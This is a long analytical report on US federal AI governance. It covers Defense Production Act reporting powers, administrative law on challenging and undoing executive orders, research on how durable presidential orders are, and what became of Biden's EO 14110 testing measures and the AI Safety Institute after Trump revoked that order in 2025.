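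The DPA came up again in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of its technology. The AP reported that officials warned they might invoke the act if the company refused, and that some experts said such a use would be unprecedented. Lawfare thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, a far stronger power than the one Biden had used. An analysis carried by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) concluded that Biden's precedent "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. Biden had treated AI companies as covered by the act, but he had only asked them for information.

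If Congress lets the DPA lapse on 11 December 2026, the president's power to demand information under section 705 could be disputed. The section grants that power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the section itself expires with most of the act. The government could argue that the two extra years have begun, and a company could answer that the section granting them has expired.

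### Who can sue, and over what

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge the final decisions of federal agencies. In Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that the president is not an "agency" under the act. A court can still decide whether the president violated the Constitution, but it can't use the act to review whether he acted reasonably.

Agencies that carry out an executive order can be sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, although the president cannot. A company could not have used the Act to challenge Biden's signing of EO 14110, but it could have sued BIS over a final reporting rule, and perhaps over the compulsory survey of January 2024. It could not normally have sued over the proposed rule, because BIS might still have changed or dropped it.

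When a company can't sue under that act, it can sometimes ask a court to stop an official who is acting without any legal authority. The judges in the Reich case allowed such a claim against Clinton's labour secretary. The government could cite Dalton v. Specter (1994), a case about closing military bases, in which the Supreme Court held that judges can't review a president's choice when a statute leaves it to his discretion. Section 705 contains the words "in his discretion". A court might still decide whether the information had anything to do with the DPA, while leaving the president to judge how much of it he needed.

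A company could also refuse to answer and wait for the government to act. Officials can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena, and anyone who disobeys the court's order can be punished for contempt. Wilful refusal to provide required information is also a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The company could argue in its defence that the demand was unlawful, but few executives would risk prosecution to test that argument.

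A plaintiff must show a concrete injury of its own. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation could file comments on the BIS rule, but it did not train frontier models and would not have had to report anything. Bullock therefore expected any lawsuit would have to come from one of the leading laboratories, and he saw no sign that they wanted to sue. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of four, more time to answer and careful handling of its data. OpenAI wanted BIS to limit itself to standardised information relevant to national security. Neither objected to compulsory reporting itself, and both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

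People who want more testing have even less access to the courts. Someone who fears a dangerous model can't sue an agency for missing a deadline in an executive order, since the standard closing clause gives outsiders no enforceable rights. Companies also have little to challenge in EO 14409, because its testing is voluntary and Trump disclaimed any power to impose licences.

### Cancelling an order and undoing a rule

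A president can cancel an executive order at any time by issuing another, without giving reasons, consulting the public, or showing that the old order failed.

An agency that wants to undo a finished rule must normally repeat the procedure for making one, including public comments. This often takes a year or longer. The agency must also explain the change, under a standard set by FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to punish broadcasters for isolated swear words that it had previously tolerated. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that the new policy is better. It owes a fuller explanation if it contradicts its own earlier findings or if people have come to depend on the old policy.

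The first Trump administration lost a case of this kind in 2020. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which the homeland security secretary created by memorandum in 2012, protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had been brought to the country as children. The department tried to end the programme in 2017. In Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California, the Supreme Court agreed that the department could end the programme but found its explanation inadequate. Officials had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while withdrawing other benefits, or weighed how much people had come to rely on the programme. An agency may therefore have to justify ending even a programme that it created by memorandum.

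If BIS had finished its reporting rule before January 2025, Trump could not have repealed it just by revoking EO 14110. BIS would have had to explain why it no longer needed information that it had called important to national defence a few months earlier. It could have done so, for instance by giving more weight to the burden on developers, but this would have taken time.

A finished rule could still have been cancelled by Congress or left unenforced. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and a new Congress can do this to rules from the last months of the previous administration. BIS could also have left the rule in place and stopped enforcing it. The Supreme Court held in Heckler v. Chaney (1985) that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

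It is also unclear who would have sued over a repeal. The people in the immigration case stood to lose their work permits and protection from deportation, whereas a repeal would have reduced AI developers' paperwork. A member of the public would have struggled to show that the loss of confidential reports only officials could read had harmed them personally.

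## What makes a presidential order last

A president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, but Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, examined nearly 6,500 executive orders from 1937 to January 2021 and found that presidents had revoked only about a quarter of them. This measures formal durability, or how long an order stays in force on paper. Practical durability is how long the order's effects last, whether or not it is still in force. An order on AI testing could stay in force after officials stopped reading the test results, and companies could keep testing after a president revoked the order that made them start.

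### Orders without effects, and effects without orders

On his second day in office, in January 2009, Obama ordered the military prison at Guantánamo Bay closed within a year. It still held about 240 detainees. Congress restricted the use of federal money to move them, and the Bush administration had gathered little evidence that prosecutors could use in court. Obama never closed the prison. His order remained formally in effect for nine years, until Trump reversed it in January 2018, but it achieved little.

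Under Obama, the Justice Department issued memoranda telling its officials to leave most state-approved cannabis businesses alone. Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the memoranda in January 2018. According to *Persistent unilateral action* (Foster, 2024), a study of why some presidential policies survive a hostile successor, there was no clear sign two years later that the department had resumed enforcement.

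Presidents sometimes choose to preserve the effects of an order they revoke. In 1987 Ronald Reagan revoked several orders, including one on appointing former volunteers to the civil service, but added that benefits already conferred under it "shall not be affected" (Reagan Library, 1987).

An order can also last because it had little effect. Grossmann (2024), in *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?*, describes Lowande's finding that presidents often use such actions to claim credit rather than to change policy. A successor gains little by cancelling such an order, unless the cancellation itself brings good publicity.

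### Which orders presidents revoke

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied the formal durability of orders from 1937 to 2013 with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. For each year that an order had been in force, she estimated the risk that a president would revoke it in that year. The method allows for the fact that an order from 2012 has had much less time to attract a revocation than one from 1940, which a simple count ignores. The standard model has this form:

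risk at age t = baseline risk at age t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the order or of the political situation, and each b measures how strongly that feature changes the risk. For example, if b were 0.2 for having a president from the other party in office, the risk under such a president would be about 22 per cent higher at every age.

Thrower found that orders tended to last longer if the president signed them while the other party controlled Congress. She reasons that a president facing a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which later presidents have less reason to cancel. Orders that rested on a recent statute also lasted longer. Presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors whose views were far from their own.

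Foster suggests another reason for the effect of a hostile Congress. A president who can't get laws passed has more policies to choose from when issuing orders, and may pick those most likely to win lasting support. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower points to how officials prepare orders. Conflict between the branches may lead to better drafting and wider agreement. She also cites preliminary evidence from the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige that longer discussion among agencies makes orders last longer.

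These results are less solid than they look. When Lowande and Poznansky repeated Thrower's analysis, they found 65 orders matched to the wrong revoking president in the data. The results were broadly similar after they corrected these errors, but adding or removing background variables, such as inflation or the president's approval rating, could make almost any of the main effects positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The effect of disagreement between the old president and the new one held up best, so it is the most reliable of these findings.

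A later manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, examines conditions when a president might revoke an order as well as when a predecessor signed it. It covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders in force at some point between 1955 and 2013. Presidents revoked 32.9 per cent of them and substantially amended another 11.2 per cent. The average risk of revocation was 1.1 per cent a year. The odds of revocation were 86 per cent lower when the opposing party controlled Congress than when the president's own party did. Well-publicised and complex orders were more vulnerable. An order is therefore most at risk when it is well publicised and a new president from the other party takes office with their own party controlling Congress.

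### Results that a successor cannot undo

Lowande and Poznansky argue that the content of an order matters as well as its politics. They use the term "outcome immutability" for the degree to which an order's results would remain after a successor cancelled it. A president has less reason to spend time cancelling an order if doing so would change little.

They counted an order's results as immutable if the order did at least one of these things:

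- released assets or people that the government could not get back, such as land it had sold or secrets it had published
- moved or physically altered property
- assigned assets or people to a specific purpose, such as land to target practice

An order that created a commission or asked for recommendations didn't count, even if the recommendations later led to something permanent. The two researchers classified 63 per cent of the orders by searching their titles for set phrases, and read the rest without knowing who had signed them or when. In a trial on 200 orders, they agreed on 88.5 per cent.

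About 41 per cent of orders met the test. Leaving out ceremonial orders, presidents had revoked 21 per cent of those with immutable results and 30 per cent of the others, a gap of nine percentage points. Part of that gap might come from the politics of the time, so the researchers also estimated the chance that an order would be revoked in the next full presidential term:

| | Chance of revocation in the next term |
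|---|---|
| Average order | 11 per cent |
| Effect of immutable results | 6.6 points lower |
| Effect of a next president from the other party | About 4.5 points higher |
| Effect of signing while one party held both Congress and the presidency | About 3 points higher |

The theory also implies that a change of party should matter less for orders whose results cannot be undone. The estimates point that way, but the difference was not statistically significant. A president may still want to cancel a rival's order for show.

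Their clearest case is military equipment for the police. Since 1997 the federal government has given surplus military equipment to local police forces. In 2015, after criticism of heavily armed police in Ferguson, Missouri, Obama signed EO 13688, which recalled grenade launchers, bayonets, tracked armoured vehicles and some camouflage clothing, and banned further transfers of .50-calibre weapons. Police forces gave up the recalled items within six months. The military had no use for most of them and storage was expensive, so it scrapped much of the equipment, and a National Guard unit in Michigan blew up old armoured vehicles in target practice.

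Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the vehicles were gone. The value of controlled equipment in police hands fell from about $1.17 billion at the end of Obama's presidency to $1.13 billion at the end of 2018. No force received the .50-calibre weapons now available again. Scrapping explains this less well than it explains the missing vehicles, because Obama had banned the weapons without recalling them. According to the study's supplement, police forces also had reason to be cautious, because they paid for shipping and the next president might have taken controversial items back.

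The nine-point gap also has a weakness, because some orders with immutable results are for one-off jobs, such as setting up a board to settle a railway strike. Once the strike is over, no president needs to cancel the order, so its formal survival doesn't show that its results were hard to reverse. In partial answer, Lowande and Poznansky used other scholars' ratings of orders from 1947 to 2002 and found that those with immutable results tended to be more important than the rest. But they inferred each order's results from its text and assumed that officials had carried it out.

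### Orders that create their own defenders

Foster argues that if an order makes the people who gain from it richer or better organised, they may be able to protect the policy from the next president. Political scientists call this policy feedback. It can happen even when a policy would be physically easy to reverse.

In his mathematical model, policy is a point on a line and starts at zero. A group of reformers and the president want to move it in the negative direction, while Congress prefers a positive point, c. A law can move policy any distance, but the president acting alone can move it only a distance d. The reformers and their opponents both spend money and effort to influence the politicians.

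Let a be the reformers' initial advantage in resources over their opponents. If a is greater than c + d, the reformers can push Congress further than the president could go alone, and they get a law. If a is smaller, they have to settle for an order. Unless their opponents are much stronger, the president uses all the power available and moves policy to −d.

A new president and Congress then take over, and both prefer c. In the simple version that Foster uses for illustration, policy ends up at:

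c − a − 2βd

Here β is the strength of the feedback, or how much each group's resources change when policy moves by one unit. The factor of two appears because the reformers gain resources while their opponents lose them.

Suppose that c is 1, d is 0.5 and a is 0.5. The reformers are too weak for a law, so the president moves policy to −0.5 by order. Under the new government, policy goes to 0.5 − β:

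| Feedback (β) | Policy under the new government | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | The new government undoes the order and moves policy further the other way |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | Part of the change survives |
| 1.2 | −0.7 | The reformers gain more than the order gave them |

Foster counts only the last case as persistence, a demanding standard. In the model, presidents also tend to use orders for causes whose supporters are too weak to win a law, and that weakness later makes it hard for them to defend their gains. He calls this a selection effect. It could make orders look more fragile than statutes even if both were equally easy to cancel in law.

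Cannabis fits the model well. After Colorado and Washington voted in 2012 to legalise recreational use, the Justice Department chose not to stop them. Growers and shops made money, paid taxes and employed people, and spending on lobbying for legalisation rose sharply. When Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded that policy in 2018, Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, held up 20 Justice Department nominations for three months. He let them proceed after receiving a promise that the department would leave his state's industry alone.

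This is only one case, and state law and the voters who had approved it also protected the industry. The model also doesn't provide a way to measure β in advance, and it is easy to call feedback strong after a policy has survived. Still, the model draws attention to who profits from an order and whether they can fight for it.

### How far the revocation figures can be trusted

A single order accounts for a large share of the revocations in the historical record. On 25 February 1986, Reagan signed EO 12553, which revoked 386 "obsolete and/or inactive" orders, according to a White House fact sheet in the Reagan Library (1986). The order's text, also in the Reagan Library (1986), shows that these included rules on dating presidential documents and on gold recovered from natural deposits. John Roberts, the future chief justice and then a White House lawyer, noted in *Executive Order Entitled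 "Revocation of Various Executive Orders"* (1986) that his office had been given only a few hours to review the draft.

Thrower's data includes more than 360 of these orders, which make up about 23 per cent of all revocations. Her main effects became weaker when she left them out. The share of orders that presidents had revoked by 2021 also falls, from about 25 per cent to about 19 per cent, if Reagan's clean-up is excluded. Lowande and Poznansky avoid much of the problem by looking only at the next presidential term, since clean-ups mostly remove much older orders.

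A president may revoke an order without disagreeing with it. Presidents of the same party as the signer carried out most revocations, and in about 29 per cent of cases the signer revoked his own order. Some of these presidents were replacing an order with a newer version. Researchers who study only revocations can't tell these replacements from abandoned policies, and they miss policies that lapse while the order remains in force.

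The older averages may also be a poor guide to current presidents. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's on taking office, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. On the first day of his second term, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda by his own count, including EO 14110 (text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). A year later, The Washington Times (2026) reported that he had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or 64 per cent, compared with a historical 11 per cent chance of revocation in the next term.

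### What the research predicts for test reports

A requirement that AI companies report safety tests is unlikely to be formally durable, because officials have to keep enforcing it and a president can stop future reports at once by cancelling it. Lowande and Poznansky would not normally count such a requirement as having immutable results, because it delegates a power and asks for information. They counted only 9.6 per cent of the 104 technology orders in their data as having such results.

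EO 14110 had other features that the research associates with revocation. It was long and well known, and in January 2025 it passed to a president from the other party whose allies controlled both houses of Congress. Its reporting duty relied on a statute from 1950, so it would not have had the advantage that Thrower found for recent laws. Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed the order, which would suggest a longer life, but Democrats controlled the Senate, and the effect of a hostile Congress is among the less reliable findings.

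The closest historical parallel is an April 1992 order in which George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they didn't have to join a union. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Obama reversed course again in January 2009. Each reversal came within weeks of a new party taking the White House. Contractors only had to put up a notice, so the rule created no new industry that would fight to keep it.

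Companies do the work of producing test reports, while the benefit is spread across a public that mostly doesn't know the reports exist. A large developer might support the reporting duty if it burdened smaller rivals more, but at BIS's estimate of about 333 hours a year per company, the burden was too small to make much difference. Firms that sell testing services would have more reason to defend the duty, but Biden's order didn't require developers to hire them.

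Some effects of a reporting duty should outlast it. Officials can keep the reports they have already received and use what they learned from them. Unlike the effect of scrapping an armoured vehicle, though, this benefit fades quickly, because each test result describes one model and developers soon replace it. A government that stops receiving reports soon knows little about the newest models.

A government testing team is more likely to last than a reporting duty. Lowande and Poznansky count some new offices with their own resources and functions as immutable results, including a consumer information centre that a president created by order. A team's staff can find other work, and companies that value its expertise may defend it. The theories therefore predict that a testing team could survive after the order that gave it much of its early work is cancelled.

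Companies may also keep testing, but that would be weak evidence that the order had a lasting effect. Before Biden signed it, Anthropic, OpenAI and others had already promised to test their models, and they have commercial reasons to find faults before their customers do. To credit the order, one would need to find tests that companies began because of it and continued after it ended.

Secrecy makes the reporting duty easier to end quietly. In 1982 Reagan made it easier for officials to keep documents classified, and declassification fell from about 33 million pages a year under Jimmy Carter to about 10 million. An oversight office regularly published figures on declassification, so journalists and historians could see what they stood to lose. They protested, and Lowande and Poznansky credit such groups with limiting Reagan's reversal. Outsiders had no comparable figures on AI test reports,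 so they could not have told from public records whether the reports had become less frequent or stopped.

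## What ended and what survived when the 2023 order was revoked

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked EO 14110 without giving a reason that concerned AI. He did so through EO 14148, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). EO 14110 is the 59th of the 78 measures it cancelled, listed between an order on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening paragraphs of EO 14148, Trump complained instead about diversity programmes, open borders, "climate extremism" and regulation.

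### The reasons and the review

Trump gave his reasons three days later in EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that certain existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free from ideological bias. The administration also accused Biden of imposing "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" (quoted in the trade publication PPC Land, 2026). By December 2025 Trump was calling the old order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). Neither January order mentions a specific company or model that the reporting duty had delayed.

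EO 14148 revoked Biden's 2023 order before EO 14179 was issued, but people often credit EO 14179 with the revocation. Trump did so himself in the December order, and O'Brien and Parvini (2025) of the Associated Press described EO 14179 as an order that "will revoke past government policies". EO 14179 dealt with what agencies had done while the 2023 order was in force, because cancelling an order doesn't automatically cancel the memoranda, guidance and surveys that officials have produced under it.

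Trump told three White House advisers to review all of these actions immediately and find any that conflicted with his policy of American "global AI dominance". Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind those that did, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If an agency couldn't finish at once, it had to grant every exemption that the existing rules permitted, so a measure could stop having effect before it was formally repealed. Trump set no deadline for the review, although he gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda on agencies' use of AI. Six months later his AI Action Plan still recommended that agencies identify, revise or repeal regulations that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", as Time reported.

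### The fate of each measure

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced its main memorandum on AI in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Trump revoked Biden's separate order on AI data centres in July 2025, according to the federal code notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. In June 2026, he replaced Biden's national security memorandum on AI with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

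| Measure | Legal form | Fate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report safety tests | Section of an executive order, using the DPA | Ended with the order | 20 January 2025 | White House |
| Quarterly reports to BIS | Proposed agency rule under the DPA | Never became final and lost the order behind it | 20 January 2025 | White House |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers | Proposed agency rule under IEEPA | Never became final, though the emergency behind it continued | 20 January 2025 | White House |
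| Testing of agencies' own AI (M-24-10) | OMB memorandum | OMB replaced it and kept testing before use | 3 April 2025 | OMB |
| NIST testing guidance | Voluntary guidance | Came under review, but neither January order withdrew it | 23 January 2025 | Federal Register |
| National security memorandum on AI (NSM-25) | Presidential memorandum | Trump replaced it and kept a testing duty | 5 June 2026 | White House |
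| AI data centres (EO 14141) | Executive order | Trump revoked it through a new order | 23 July 2025 | Counsel Stack |

### Reports from companies

The duty to report safety tests ended on the first day, but the legal power behind it survived. The DPA remained in force, and the 78 cancelled measures did not include Obama's order delegating that power to the Commerce Department. BIS could have surveyed AI developers again in February 2025 without new authority from Congress or the president. But it was no longer under orders to do so, and after EO 14179 another survey would have gone against the president's stated policy.

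The two proposed rules were easy to abandon because an agency can leave a proposal unfinished. BIS had 101 days between the close of public comments on its quarterly reporting proposal and Trump's inauguration, which is little time to complete a rule. The proposal on foreign cloud customers had been public for almost a year, so lack of time is a weaker explanation for its failure.

The cloud proposal was also partly based on an order older than Biden's. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump signed EO 13984, which called for rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden took his definitions of cloud services and foreign customers from that order, as the text in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) shows. Trump didn't cancel EO 13984 in 2025, and that March he told the speaker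 of the House that Obama's national emergency over cyberattacks was still in effect. The Commerce Department therefore kept a basis for the identity checks, but it lost the instruction Biden had added to make cloud companies report when a foreign customer was training a powerful model.

### Testing rules for agencies' own AI

Federal agencies still have to test some AI before they use it. Biden's M-24-10 memo, issued in March 2024, required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affected people's rights or safety. In M-25-21, OMB merged the rights and safety groups into a single category of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Examples include programs that diagnose patients, forecast crime or control traffic.

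Before using such a program, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world, and plan how to reduce the risks. Suppose a benefits agency buys a program that looks for fraudulent claims, and the vendor won't disclose the model or its data. The agency can enter sample claims and examine what the program flags, or give the vendor test cases and obtain the results. It must also write an impact assessment covering the program's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the program reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then keep monitoring the program and safely stop using it if it falls short of the minimum practices.

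These tests show whether a particular tool does its job in a particular office. They are not designed to find out whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon, which was one subject of the reports that ended in January 2025. An agency could therefore comply fully with M-25-21 without learning anything about the most dangerous abilities of the model in its software.

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two memoranda and found more continuity than they had expected. OMB kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officer in each agency, the public inventory of uses and the requirement to stop using AI that doesn't comply. Both versions required testing before use. Friedler had contributed to the Biden memorandum while working at the White House, so she had some reason to look for continuity, but the texts support the finding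 on testing.

OMB cut the memorandum from about 14,700 words to 9,700. The cuts removed two protections for individuals:

- agencies no longer have to notify people whom an AI-assisted decision has harmed
- they no longer have to let people opt out of such decisions

OMB also dropped the words "equity" and "bias", along with a separate duty to monitor for discrimination. Agencies must now look for effects that may break laws on privacy, civil rights or civil liberties. Under Biden's wording they also had to deal with harmful bias that was not already illegal. Friedler and Selbst think this change weakens the requirements, probably intentionally, though they accept that OMB may have made some other cuts only to save words.

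The new memorandum also gave agencies more time. Biden's deadline for compliance, 1 December 2024, had passed before Trump took office. OMB gave agencies 365 days from 3 April 2025 to show compliance, which moved the deadline to April 2026, sixteen months after Biden's. An agency that had missed the first deadline could keep using an untested high-impact program until April 2026 without breaching the new one.

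Agencies can avoid the tests in several ways. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, but the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Some agencies have stricter standards. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow these practices, and the memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

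After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs, the State Department, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Some had reclassified programs so they no longer counted as high-impact.

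Reclassification can be legitimate, since a program on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses might only sort documents for an official who decides independently. But reclassification also lets an agency avoid testing by understating a program's role. The agency has to explain the change in writing to its own chief AI officer and publish a summary, so the first check comes from inside the agency.

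Compliance on paper is also weak evidence that the tests are good. In an account of agencies' compliance plans, FedScoop reported that the Labor Department had introduced a detailed impact assessment form, kept in a "secure repository". The Department of Homeland Security had completed a risk management framework that it had promised a year earlier. These steps suggest that officials were still building the system under Trump, but they don't show how many programs failed a test or how many were switched off as a result.

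### Guidance from NIST

NIST's testing guidance was voluntary from the start, so companies could keep using it after the order was revoked on 20 January 2025. Biden had requested much of it to supplement two older NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 and the Secure Software Development Framework, neither of which depended on his order.

The guidance lost its link to the reporting duty, which had given developers a reason to follow it. After the revocation, they had reason to follow it only if they found the guidance itself useful.

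A government hostile to regulation also had little to gain from withdrawing the Risk Management Framework. Friedler and Selbst point out that the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A company with a high tolerance can follow it while doing almost nothing to reduce its risks.

### The national security memorandum and the data centre order

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024. EO 14110 had required him to write it, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Shaw (2025) noted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could rescind it on his first day. Instead, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to cancel. The 45 days ended in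 early March 2025, but NSM-25 stayed in force until 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months after EO 14110 was revoked.

In NSPM-11, which replaced it, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the military's adoption of AI. But he required "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of the AI that the security agencies adopt, and gave the director of the NSA, the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for this. M-25-21, which sets rules for the government's ordinary AI, excludes national security systems, but a separate policy for AI in those systems was to follow it as closely as appropriate.

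The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, criticized the memorandum, NSPM-11, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that Trump gave only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, grouped NSPM-11 with the June order on AI testing as signs of a more cautious administration. NSPM-11's testing requirement gives Klare some support because it is explicit and has a deadline, but its purpose is mainly to make systems dependable for the people who use them. Trump also told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The testing methods may be classified, so outsiders may never be able to judge how strict they are.

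Biden's data centre order, EO 14141, is a useful comparison, although it concerned infrastructure more than testing. Biden signed it on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Trump did not revoke it on his first day, though he did revoke an order Biden had signed two days later on federal jobs for former AmeriCorps volunteers. He revoked EO 14141 in July through EO 14318, which still supported building data centres but set his own terms and aimed to speed up permits.

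### What best predicted survival

Seven measures are too few for statistics, and a single president decided what happened to them. They can still show where some explanations fail.

**Legal form.** Congress had ordered OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, first in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and again in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Trump could have the memorandum rewritten, but OMB still had to have one. The DPA allowed a president to demand reports from companies but didn't require him to. A statute that requires action therefore protected testing better than one that only permits it. But legal form doesn't explain why OMB removed the protections for individuals, which were in the same memorandum as the testing rules. Nor does it explain why Trump chose to keep NSM-25 for more than a year when he could have cancelled it at any time.

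How close a measure was to completion only partly explains whether it survived. The unfinished rules disappeared, while the finished OMB memorandum had a successor with much the same structure. But the reporting duty was already working when Trump ended it, as BIS had sent its first survey a year earlier and developers had filed reports. The data centre order, which agencies had barely begun to carry out, lasted six months longer than the reporting duty. Completion might have mattered more if BIS had finished a binding rule, because it would then have had to justify a repeal, but none of the seven measures had reached that stage.

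Political visibility seems to predict which titles and phrases a new president removes better than it predicts what happens to the work done under them. EO 14110 was Biden's best-known AI policy, and Trump cancelled it on his first day. The equity language in M-24-10 was also an obvious target. But technical obscurity can't explain why testing survived in M-24-10, because Trump named the memo in EO 14179. He didn't ignore NSM-25 either, since it fell under the review he ordered on his first day.

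**Usefulness to the new government** is the explanation that fits best. Officials need a way to find out whether the software they buy works, whoever is president. Friedler and Selbst make a similar argument about M-25-21, though they also mention a simpler reason for continuity, which is that some of the same people worked on AI policy under both presidents. Lynne Parker, for example, held White House posts on AI in Trump's first term, under Biden and in Trump's second term.

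The reporting duty is hard to explain this way. The reports covered whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, and by June 2026 Trump wanted information on that same subject. PPC Land called his new testing scheme "a voluntary version of almost exactly what was abolished", which overstates the likeness because Biden had required companies to report results but not to hand over models. Still, the government had given up a source of information that it later tried to replace. Usefulness predicts survival only if it is judged by what incoming officials believed they needed in January 2025, when they saw the reports as a burden on American companies.

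A simpler guide to which duties survive is who had to carry them out, and this can be checked before a new president takes office. The testing duties that survived fell on government agencies, while the compulsory duties on AI developers ended. The plan for foreign cloud customers is a partial exception, because Trump left in place a basis for requiring private companies to check those customers' identities, which he had ordered himself in 2021.

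## Testing institutes and changes of government

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, the US government's testing team, inside NIST in November 2023, after Biden gave NIST work on AI testing in EO 14110. Because no presidential order had created the institute, it was not among the 78 measures that Trump cancelled on his first day. To close it, he would have had to instruct the department to do so or persuade Congress to stop funding it, and he did neither. In Britain, the Labour government that took office in 2024 likewise kept the testing institute it inherited from the Conservatives.

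Both institutes still exist in December 2026, under new names. How well they have survived depends on what one counts.

### What an institute can lose without closing

An office can lose its experts and keep its name, or change its name while the same people go on with the same work. For a body that tests AI models, at least six things can last or lapse separately:

- its name
- its staff and leaders
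- its budget
- its mission, or the risks it is supposed to look for
- its access to models, above all before their release
- the publication of its results

Different people control a testing institute's name, mission, budget, access to models, staffing and publications. A minister can change the name or mission in a day, while in the United States Congress sets the budget. Companies decide whether to share their models unless a law requires them to. Staff can resign, and anyone skilled enough to test frontier models can look for work at the companies that build them. Officials can stop publication with a single instruction, which they need not make public.

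A government can weaken an institute without closing it. It can leave the director's post empty, narrow the institute's mission and stop publishing its reports, all without an order in the Federal Register. Outsiders may take months to notice this kind of decline, whereas they can see at once when a president revokes an order.

A testing institute that loses early access sees a model when the public does, too late to warn its developer before release. If it keeps access but stops publishing, it can still warn the developer and brief officials, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted on the warnings. Renaming the institute changes nothing by itself, though staff and companies may take the new name as a sign of what the new government wants.

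### The American institute's new name and mission

In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements that gave the institute access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Either company could have stopped sharing its models without breaking the law. But the agreements didn't depend on EO 14110, so they stayed in place when Trump revoked it.

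The institute used this access to test OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, ahead of its release. It ran the tests with its British counterpart, UK AISI, which published an account of the evaluation on 18 December 2024, a month before Trump took office.

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the institute went through "significant changes" at the start of Trump's term and that observers expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Slides that NIST (2025) prepared for an advisory committee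 show that it stayed inside NIST.

Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation. CIO Dive quoted him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But the institute had no power to limit anyone. It could publish voluntary guidance and test the models that companies chose to share.

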